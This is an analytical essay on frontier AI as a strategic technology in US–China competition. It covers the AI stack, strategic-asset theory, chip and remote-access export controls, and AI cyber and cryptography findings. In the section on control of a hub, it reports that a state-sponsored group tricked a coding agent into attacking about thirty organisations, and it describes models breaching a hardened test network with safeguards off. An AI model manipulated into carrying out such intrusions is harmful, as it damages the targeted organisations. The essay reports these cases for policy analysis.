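# Frontier AI as a strategic technology in the competition between the United States and China

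## What is frontier AI, and which parts of it can a government control?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. These models write software, answer questions, read documents and work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats a model as frontier only while it matches or exceeds the best models of its day.

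A small number of companies in the United States and China make nearly all of these models. The American leaders are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and SpaceXAI also build large models. The Chinese developers include the technology giants Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and startups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu (GLM). Most other countries buy or download what these firms produce. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that Washington and Beijing can now decide which foreign countries use the most capable systems, and that both have shown they are willing to do so. The extent of that power depends on what a model physically is and where it is located.

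A model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers. During training, computers run huge quantities of text and other data through the model and gradually adjust the weights to improve its predictions. A second phase, post-training, trains the model in particular skills such as programming. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026.

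Training a frontier model produces a file of weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, its weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, which would fit on an ordinary external hard drive. Producing such a file is far harder than storing it. By Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate, staying at the frontier costs between 2 and 3.5 times as much every year as it did the year before.

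### One request, layer by layer

When an engineer at a bank in Brazil asks a coding assistant to find a bug in a payments program, the request passes through several layers, which the industry calls the AI stack. A government could withhold something at each layer.

The engineer sees only the application, a program that gathers the question and the relevant code and sends them over the internet to a model. A government could order the application's maker to close the bank's account, but that alone would do little more than inconvenience the bank, which could look for another assistant that uses the same model.

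The hosted model is at the other end, and it stays on machines that the provider or a cloud company runs. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that customers can reach most top American models only this way, through a paid subscription or an API (a channel through which one program uses another). The bank receives answers but never the weights, so it cannot run the model itself if the answers stop. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that an administrative order can end such access at any time, without notice and usually without any remedy under the customer's contract. In June 2026, the US government required a licence for foreign use of two Anthropic models, and the company responded by switching them off for everyone.

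A government can also forbid the developer to send the weights abroad. The Brazilian bank could still use the model, because its answers could come from a data centre in Virginia. The ban is meant to keep the weights from anyone who would run the model without the developer, and it fails if even one copy leaks.

Running the model takes a data centre, which the developer often does not own. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, notes that the largest cloud companies all offer models from firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic alongside open-weight ones. A government can therefore give orders to cloud companies as well as developers, such as forbidding them to rent machines to certain foreign customers, even where no chip crosses a border. In April 2026 Epoch AI described Chinese customers' use of data centres outside China as generally permitted under US rules, subject to sanctions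 checks and limits on end use. By late November the Commerce Department had tightened those rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, and Zhipu had reportedly delayed its planned releases because it lacked advanced chips.

The bottom layer consists of chips, specialised processors that multiply the bank's text against the weights and produce the answer a fragment at a time. Very few companies supply them. Nvidia's products account for over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. The United States restricts sales of the best chips to China, but withholding chips works slowly. Those already in a data centre keep running, so the buyer loses only the capacity it would have added, whereas a customer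 of a hosted model can lose the service the same day.

Every layer of the stack depends on people and know-how. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) count a skilled workforce among the limits on a nation's AI capacity, together with electricity, water, data sets and chips. A state can restrict the sharing of technical knowledge even inside its own borders. US law, for example, treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the country as a "deemed export". A state has much less control over where people choose to work. So far their choices have favoured the United States. Qian reports that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. But Woodward and Rogoyski cite an 89% fall since 2017 in the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States.

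### What changes when anyone can download the weights

Everything above applies to models whose developers keep the weights private. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them. If the Brazilian bank downloads Kimi K3 and runs it on its own machines, its requests stay on those machines, and neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government can cut off its use of the model, even if Beijing later changes its mind. Moonshot also cannot enforce its safety rules on that copy or monitor it for misuse.

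The bank still needs machines to run the model. One set-up for Kimi K3 requires 64 or more AI chips, according to a report by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, cited by Tom's Hardware. That is far more than most people who download the model could obtain, so many will rent. If the bank runs its Chinese model in an American company's cloud, it no longer depends on the developer, but Washington still has leverage over it through the data centre. That leverage fades as smaller models improve. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less.

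A government also keeps its power over future versions of a released model. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that China could restrict future generations of its firms' models, so countries that had relied on Chinese releases as insurance would be left with ageing copies. That may be tolerable for a bank that wants a stable tool, but probably not for one defending its network against attackers with newer models.

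American models are generally hosted and Chinese models generally open-weight, but there are exceptions. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, which is on Epoch AI's list of models, is available only through an API, while anyone can download Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The difference has more to do with business than with nationality. American firms earn large sums by charging for access. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by 80,000 Hours, estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Giving models away has won these Chinese companies users around the world whom they might not otherwise have reached.

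### Where the two countries stand in December 2026

The strongest public models are American and the best open-weight models are Chinese. Tom's Hardware reported that in late November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored between the two. A recent change in how the firm calculates the index disadvantaged Chinese models and accounts for part of the gap.

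Points are hard to interpret, so analysts usually convert them into a capability lag, the time since the leading models scored what the follower scores now. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days behind. 80,000 Hours, drawing on dozens of tests, estimates a longer lag of six and a half months for China's best models. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The lag also varies by skill. In October Epoch AI measured a lag of six to seven months for open-weight models in cyber capabilities, compared with a general lag of four months in the first part of the year.

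*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-run newspaper China Daily, puts the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. Two models can differ only slightly in score and still be several months apart. On Epoch AI's index, the four-month lag of early 2026 corresponded to eight points, or about 5% of the leading models' scores of just under 160. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 were separated by roughly the same distance, and customers would not have regarded them as interchangeable. The lag in months is more useful for questions of control because it indicates how long a restriction on one country's models could keep an ability out of reach.

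Compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, is much less evenly spread than capability. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 was in the United States by October 2026 and about 10% was in China, including the chips China makes for itself. These figures are rough: they imply a ratio of about seven to one, while 80,000 Hours gives 16 to one. The ratio depends on whether one counts chips by location or by owner, and on whether one includes smuggled chips, which by Epoch AI's median estimate would make up about a third of China's total. The United States leads under any plausible method. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

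Domestic chip production will not close the gap soon either. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The central puzzle of the competition is how Chinese developers stay within months of the frontier with so little hardware. Followers may need less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-5, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored almost as well.

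### Export controls and licences

Export controls are the main legal tool for withholding any of these layers from foreigners. They require the government's permission, called a licence, before a given item or technology is sent to a foreign country or person. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and administers most of the rules for commercial technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A company that wants to ship a controlled item tells the bureau what the item is, where it is going and who will use it. The bureau may then approve the shipment, refuse it or attach conditions.

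The procedure is simplest for chips, which are countable objects with serial numbers and shipping addresses. In January 2026 the bureau adopted a rule under which it reviews, case by case, applications to sell China chips up to the performance of Nvidia's H200. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. When someone abroad uses a hosted model, only the answers leave the country. Before June 2026, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, US practice had not generally treated a foreigner's remote use of American software as an export.

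The competition over frontier AI therefore depends on three questions. The first is whether a frontier model matters to a nation's power and security the way an advanced chip does, when a rival can match the model within months. The second is whether a state can keep control of a model, which is stored as a file and reaches its users as text. The third is whether foreign buyers will trust a model enough to keep building on it when they know another government can switch it off.

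## What makes a technology strategic, and does frontier AI qualify?

The term "strategic technology" helps only if it picks out cases where a government has a reason to step in. Officials often use it to mean only that a technology is very useful. Wheat is also very useful, but in ordinary times farmers and traders supply it without government direction.

Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, offer a test for those cases. They call an asset strategic when firms and individual branches of the armed forces, each looking after its own interests, would handle it badly for the nation, and when the resulting gain or loss falls on one nation more than on its rivals. They express this as a product:

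Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those making the decision. For instance, a firm that invents a basic technique captures only part of its value and so invests too little in it. "Nationalization" here means the degree to which the externality is a matter of rivalry between nations, not state ownership. Basic medical research is important and private firms underfund it, but its results soon reach every country, so it scores low on nationalization.

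Because the three factors are multiplied, a low score on any one of them makes the product low. If an asset scores 0.9 out of 1 on all three, the product is about 0.73. If one score drops to 0.2, the product falls to about 0.16, although the average is still about 0.67. These scores are only an illustration, since Ding and Dafoe treat the factors as matters of degree without measuring them. Their own example of an asset that is important but not strategic is the M240 machine gun, which infantry platoons cannot do without but most countries can easily make or buy.

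Rayon, by contrast, turned out to be unexpectedly strategic. In 1988 the American manufacturer Avtex announced that it was closing, and the US military realised that no one else made the rayon fibres it needed for missiles and rockets. Certifying a replacement would have taken longer than the remaining supply would last, so government and industry officials negotiated a deal to keep the company open.

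Ding and Dafoe describe three ways such externalities arise. The cumulative logic applies when early leaders gain experience and scale that newcomers cannot easily match, as with aircraft engines. The infrastructure logic applies when an asset raises productivity far beyond the firm that supplies it, as railways did in the nineteenth-century United States. The dependency logic applies to essential goods with few suppliers and few substitutes, such as nitrates. Chile produced almost 80% of the world's nitrates before the First World War, and the British blockade kept them from German explosives factories.

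A government can misapply the formula by defining the category too broadly. In 1986 the United States declared the whole machine-tool industry strategic and negotiated limits on imports from Japan and other countries. The limits also held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain, which had begun to reduce American dependence on Japan. The real dependence was in a few sub-sectors, such as machines for grinding ceramics. "AI" is at least as broad a label as "machine tools", so the formula is more informative when applied to one layer of the AI stack at a time.

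### Chips, weights and a hosted model

Advanced chips score high on every factor. Ding and Dafoe list them, with oil, among the few assets that have shown all three logics. Only a handful of firms can afford to keep up with each new generation, better chips improve products across the electronics industry, and a small group of factories supplies both weapons makers and civilian firms. A company that buys from the cheapest factory does not bear the full risk to the nation when every other company does the same. A country can also easily keep the benefit at home, because a processor can only be in one place at a time.

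The weights of a frontier model are probably as important as the chips used to train it, and a leak would have a clear externality. A developer has a commercial reason to spend as much on protecting its weights as it would lose in business if they leaked. It has much less reason to pay to prevent the harm a foreign intelligence service could do to the country with a copy.

Nationalization is the weak factor for model weights because rivals catch up within months, and on cyber tasks the lag has been shrinking. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier on these tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten in its 2025 evaluations. AISI warned that this did not predict whether open models would match the frontier's more recent jumps. Still, the exclusive benefit that private weights give their home country fades quickly,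 and almost none remains once a developer publishes them. Ding and Dafoe give basic science publications the same profile: important, with large spillovers, and open to everyone.

A hosted model is more complicated because its strategic importance depends on which country is assessing it. Ding and Dafoe limit the dependency logic to things a country must keep buying, which excludes assets such as stealth aircraft. Downloaded weights are like the aircraft in this respect, but a hosted model must be supplied continually, and customers cannot stockpile it. The dependency logic therefore applies to a country whose banks and hospitals use a foreign hosted model, and no single bank has much reason to consider the harm if all of them lost service on the same day.

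The same arrangement gives the provider leverage, but the provider captures only part of the value. When a Brazilian bank uses an American model to write better software, much of the productivity gain stays in Brazil.

### Control of a hub

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized interdependence*, explain how a state can turn that kind of dependence into power. Global networks for money and information tend to run through a few central hubs. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or deny an adversary access to it (the chokepoint effect). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence more generally as a condition in which an actor exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

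The standard example is SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange international transfers. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, recounts that American agencies used SWIFT data after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to find organisations funding terrorist groups. In 2012 the United States and Europe pressed SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks. To use a hub in these ways, a state needs both jurisdiction over it and domestic institutions able to exploit it, and Farrell and Newman chose cases that differ in both. For hosted models, the reach of American law is still in dispute.

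Hosted models allow both effects, cutting off access and watching users. The June 2026 licence requirement on Anthropic's models was a cut-off. The best public example of watching is a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how a Chinese state-sponsored group tricked the company's coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations and used it for an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic could see what the attackers were doing because it operated the model. If they had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no American company would have had a comparable view.

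Frontier AI differs from SWIFT in that customers gain little from one another's use of it. A bank uses SWIFT because other banks do, so a rival network with better software would be nearly worthless until the others moved too. The provider of a model such as Claude gets its leverage mostly from having a better model and from the trouble of switching, and a threat to withdraw the model is roughly as strong as the model's advantage over the next best one available.

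### National power through diffusion

Ding has since developed a theory that gives much less weight to owning the hub. *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, which many industries can use and which keep improving for decades. Ding argues that the advantage goes to the country that spreads such a technology most widely through its economy, wherever the first version came from. This differs from a common view in international relations, that a country rises by dominating the newest industries and collecting the profits while its lead lasts. In Ding's theory, spreading the technology depends most on the supply of ordinary engineers who can adapt it to local uses, and a few brilliant laboratories can't replace them.

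The historical cases support this fairly well. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead economically, and Ding attributes much of its lead to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American manufacturing. In the 1980s Japan took the lead in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, and the United States used computers across more of its economy.

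Ding and Dafoe give a military example on a smaller scale. Germany began the Second World War with more advanced radar than Britain, but its navy had not shared its work with the air force, and nobody had connected the radar units to the fighter squadrons. Two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected a British bombing raid, but no fighters took off to meet it. Britain had built a system that used its inferior equipment to direct its pilots.

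For AI, this means that a model in a San Francisco data centre adds little to American power until hospitals, factories and ministries reorganise their work around it. Ding and Dafoe regarded the infrastructure logic as the most central one for AI, and expected AI to take decades to spread effectively if it followed the pattern of earlier general-purpose technologies. A six-month lead in models looks small by comparison. AI may spread faster than they expected, since an office can start using a hosted model in an afternoon and no factory could adopt electric power that quickly, although reorganising the office's work around the model takes longer.

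Clancy and Naugle reach nearly the opposite position by comparing AI with combat aircraft. A small fleet of fifth-generation fighters would do well against a larger second-generation fleet, so they propose measuring national power in AI by the computing power a country can field and its number of frontier models, with the latest generation counted separately. The measure does not include how widely a country's firms and agencies use the models. They also assume that AI becomes an instrument of national power, which they acknowledge is open to debate.

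Much of this disagreement depends on what the model is used for. A country that electrifies its economy five years late can still become rich, because it does not have to beat a rival to benefit. An attack on a computer network is closer to a direct contest, so a better tool can matter as soon as someone has it.

### A hardened network and $168

AISI tested such a tool in late 2026. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it expected no model released that year to break into, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network had separate domains for corporate systems, management and research and, unlike AISI's earlier tests, no deliberately planted way in. SpecterOps, a US security firm, helped build the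 network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences.

Each model started on a machine connected to the network, without login credentials. Its only goal was to recover the scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research domain, which would give it control of the Windows systems there. The models worked out the rest themselves by forming hypotheses about the defences, running experiments and building their own tools.

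OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, as Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An unrelated technical fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Earlier in the year, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model AISI had recorded completing AISI's easier network from start to finish, which it did in three of ten attempts.

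The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. An important Windows protection was also off because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, so they started roughly where an intruder would be after an initial break-in. However, AISI thought that better supporting software, larger budgets or a human guide could improve the models' results.

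Tests on real software show more limited capabilities. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges in finding unknown flaws in real systems, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the hardest class.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, concluded that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks unaided. That is good evidence of importance. He also expected open-weight models with comparable abilities during 2027, which is evidence against a high score for nationalization. Whoever has the better model gets a head start of perhaps half a year to find flaws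 in their own systems or in someone else's.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

The finding that could have the widest consequences concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords private. In a joint statement in December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in cryptographic methods that internet users rely on. These weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards that NIST, the US government's standards body, adopted to resist future quantum computers.

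The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government before telling the public, and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithms or reveal their methods. They also brought forward their own systems' move to the newer standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) called the danger a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, while a joint statement by the NSA and two other American bodies found no "immediate and widespread threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. A security executive quoted in ITPro's *Confused by warnings* reconciled the two statements by explaining that well-implemented encryption is not about to fail everywhere, but adversaries already collect encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later, which puts anything that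 must stay secret for many years at risk now.

British officials were similarly calm. Smout's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer confirmed a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in current use, and added that 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* had described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher, neither of which affected any system in use. The December discovery does concern algorithms in use, but its seriousness is hard to judge from outside while the details are secret.

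The discovery is nonetheless the clearest example of an externality in this field, because if an attacker exploited the weaknesses, nearly all of the damage would fall on people with no connection to either company. It is also highly rivalrous for a time, since a government that alone knew of such a weakness could read its rivals' stored messages. But two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others can too, and OpenAI and Anthropic themselves point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. The advantage also shrinks as users move to the new standards, although messages already stolen stay exposed.

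### AI in the 2026 Iran war

Military use is harder to assess. The most prominent case is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. Newsweek reported in November (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*) that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

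The cause is disputed. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to old intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence of a fault in its software, according to Outlook India, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Maven reportedly used Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and said that a human makes the final decision.

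The number of targets suggests that AI sped up the work. But it doesn't show how much a frontier model contributed compared with older software, satellites and staff, and it is little evidence of whether a model six months older would have done worse. The Minab strike also shows that speed is not the same as military advantage. Iran's conduct may be better evidence of how states value the technology. Clancy and Naugle cite its targeting of data centres with drones as a direct attack on the resources behind AI.

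### The case for a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, would draw less dramatic conclusions from most of this evidence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they also consider normal technologies even though they changed the world. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting those products adopted. Capabilities can improve in months, but adoption depends on how quickly people, organisations and laws change, and it is slowest where errors are dangerous. They therefore expect the large economic effects to take decades. They are sceptical of trying to stop the technology from spreading and would rather make societies resilient to its misuse.

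Models have improved very quickly since they wrote, but this does not refute their claim, which is mainly about adoption. They and Ding largely agree about economic power, and the historical evidence supports their view.

The argument is weaker for cyber attacks and codebreaking, because an attacker doesn't need to reorganise an economy. It needs one capable model, some hours and, on the evidence of Zero Energy, a few hundred dollars. Slow adoption therefore mostly hurts defenders, who have to change how large organisations work. Britain's timetable for moving to post-quantum cryptography, for example, runs until 2035. Resilience is still the right aim, but slow defence makes a head start for defenders more valuable.

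Another objection is that frontier models are becoming a commodity. Woodward and Rogoyski recall an internal Google memo, leaked in 2023, which argued that AI laboratories had "no moat" to stop competitors from catching up. Prices lend this some support. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's figures for running one of its simulated attacks with the same volume of text. A run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, which performed at about the level of Opus 4.5, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices are per attempt, so a model with a lower price may not cost less per successful attack.

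The models differed widely on the hardest tasks. When AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, they gave it 41 recent flaws in V8, which is widely used browser software. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on about twenty of the flaws. On AISI's easier network, Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, against six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had disabled the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have had the same abilities. A team trying to find an unknown flaw before its opponent does would have to choose a model on capability, while an insurer sorting claims could probably use any of these models and choose on price.

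### Important, infrastructural or strategic?

The evidence that frontier AI is important is strong, and the cyber results alone would establish it. The case for calling it infrastructure is also good, though it rests more on theory and past technologies than on any measured effect of AI on national power. Under Ding and Dafoe's scheme, infrastructure is strategic only to the extent that its benefits stay within the nation or among its allies. A railway in Ohio mostly helped Americans, but a hosted model sold worldwide helps whoever uses it well, and users of an open-weight model don't even have to pay its maker. For AI as infrastructure, the sensible policy is to spread its use at home, and the nationality of the best model matters less than the idea of a race for first place implies.

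Frontier models are strategic in a narrower and more temporary sense than chips, which stay scarce for years, whereas a model's advantage may last two seasons. A model is strategic when it has an ability that no rival yet has, in a field where being first matters. So far, that mainly means finding flaws in software and cryptography. Hosted models are also strategic for countries that depend on them and lack a good substitute.

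Even a high score on the formula does not by itself justify any particular control. Ding and Dafoe warn that governments choose badly, overspend and attract firms seeking favours, and that this can do more harm than the market failure they set out to correct. Whether a control on models is worth that risk depends heavily on how many months of exclusive use it can add.

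## Can AI models be controlled the way advanced chips are?

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, with mixed results, even though chips are about as easy to control as any high technology. The controls have severely hindered China's chip industry, but until late 2026 they hindered its AI models much less, partly because Chinese developers kept finding lawful ways to use American chips.

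### The first chip controls

AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) dates the current campaign of export controls to 2018, when American officials started urging the Netherlands to block the sale of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. EUV machines use light to print the finest patterns on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and they cost more than $100 million each. SMIC would otherwise have received its first one in 2019.

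In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the campaign towards AI. American officials had been following research on scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers train them with more computation. If those laws held, a country without the best chips would struggle to build or run the best models. The new rule therefore restricted advanced chips, the tools for making them and computers containing them, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

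American controls alone would have left other sellers free to supply China. Japan and the Netherlands, the only other countries that make advanced chipmaking tools, soon adopted similar restrictions. Taiwan and South Korea, which manufacture high-end chips, also enforced controls, though AI Frontiers notes that theirs had loopholes.

Rules based on technical limits encourage companies to design products that fall just under them. Nvidia designed weaker chips for the Chinese market, and BIS rewrote the limits in October 2023. In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which keeps an AI processor supplied with data. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the December rules as meant to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its effort to build its own chip industry.

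### The Diffusion Rule and the H200

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended chip licensing worldwide and put AI model weights under export control for the first time. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule's stated purpose was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted security conditions.

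The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips with few restrictions. China and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect a refusal. All other countries, including Poland and India, could buy limited quantities, and more if the buyer met the security conditions.

The rule added a new entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091, to the US export control list. It covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer would have needed a licence to send these weights to most of the world. Published weights were exempt because anyone could already download them.

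Companies never had to comply with most of this. The main compliance date was 15 May 2025, and that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. But it did not formally repeal the rule for another eighteen months, and exporters disagreed about which older requirements still applied. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the announcement gave Chinese companies a way to obtain advanced chips through operations outside China, and nobody knows how many they bought. BIS (2026) responded in guidance dated 31 May that the licence requirement for companies headquartered in China predated the Diffusion Rule and that the non-enforcement policy did not cover it. The guidance let data centres keep using the chips they already had.

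Meanwhile, Washington was loosening its direct controls on China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Until then, BIS had presumed that it would refuse licences for such sales, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put case-by-case review into law in January.

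Under the strict conditions reported in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China*, an exporter had to prove that the sale would not delay any American order, and shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of those to the United States. IFP objected that the United States would still lose more from the trade than China gained while memory and factory capacity were short. By its estimate, making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's newer and faster B200s, so the United States would give up 1.7 times the processing performance of each H200 it exported. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* forecast that unrestricted sales would shrink the American advantage in computing power to between 1.2 and 6.7 times China's. The range is wide because Chinese demand is uncertain, and Beijing has discouraged its companies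 from buying.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese developers could train on advanced chips without importing any by renting time in Malaysian or Indonesian data centres. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule against this in mid-November 2026, effective 19 November. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

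Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a rule that formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. The new rule instead requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of remote computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent company is Chinese.

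The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and IFP notes that the older H100 has the same processing performance. The sum is therefore:

989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP for each H100

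12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

A Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, rounds this to 750. That is small by industry standards. At peak speed, 758 H100s perform about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. If training achieves 40% of that speed, which is a reasonable assumption, the cluster would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. It could still run existing models for customers or train modest ones.

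Much of the rule deals with obvious ways around the limit. An operator cannot split the work among several sites, because BIS counts linked data centres as one. A Chinese company cannot avoid the limit by using a foreign firm, because the rule also covers computing that a foreign customer uses to train a model for a Chinese company. Exporters have to find out how a data centre checks its customers, and if the operator will not tell them, the law presumes that they know the chips need a licence. Systems used only to recommend products or content are exempt if the operator files a report.

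The rule also requires licences for chips going to the United Arab Emirates and, with exceptions for certain companies with US ties, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the Commerce Secretary found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in the latter five countries. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

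BIS regulates computer rental, which is a service, through its controls on chips, which are goods. A data centre that wants more Nvidia chips must satisfy the exporter about who will log in to use them. BIS can't police the use of a model this way because there is no comparable shipment to control.

### What the controls did to Chinese AI

The evidence that export controls have had an effect is strongest for chip production. In 2025 the US Commerce Secretary told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips that year. China had reportedly imported about a million of Nvidia's downgraded chips legally in 2024. According to AI Frontiers, Huawei's largest supplier had been a shell company that illegally obtained more than two million chips from TSMC. Had SMIC been able to buy EUV machines, it would probably have become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. This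 counterfactual can't be tested, but it is plausible because the Chinese government would have had strong reasons to fund the expansion.

The difference in quality also remains large. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT offers 2 quadrillion operations a second for running models at low precision, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200.

China has also been unable to sell AI infrastructure abroad on any scale. By July 2025, AI Frontiers had found only one announced deal, for 3,000 Huawei chips in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government had withdrawn the announcement. China can't supply enough chips to its own developers, so it has few left to compete for foreign data centres.

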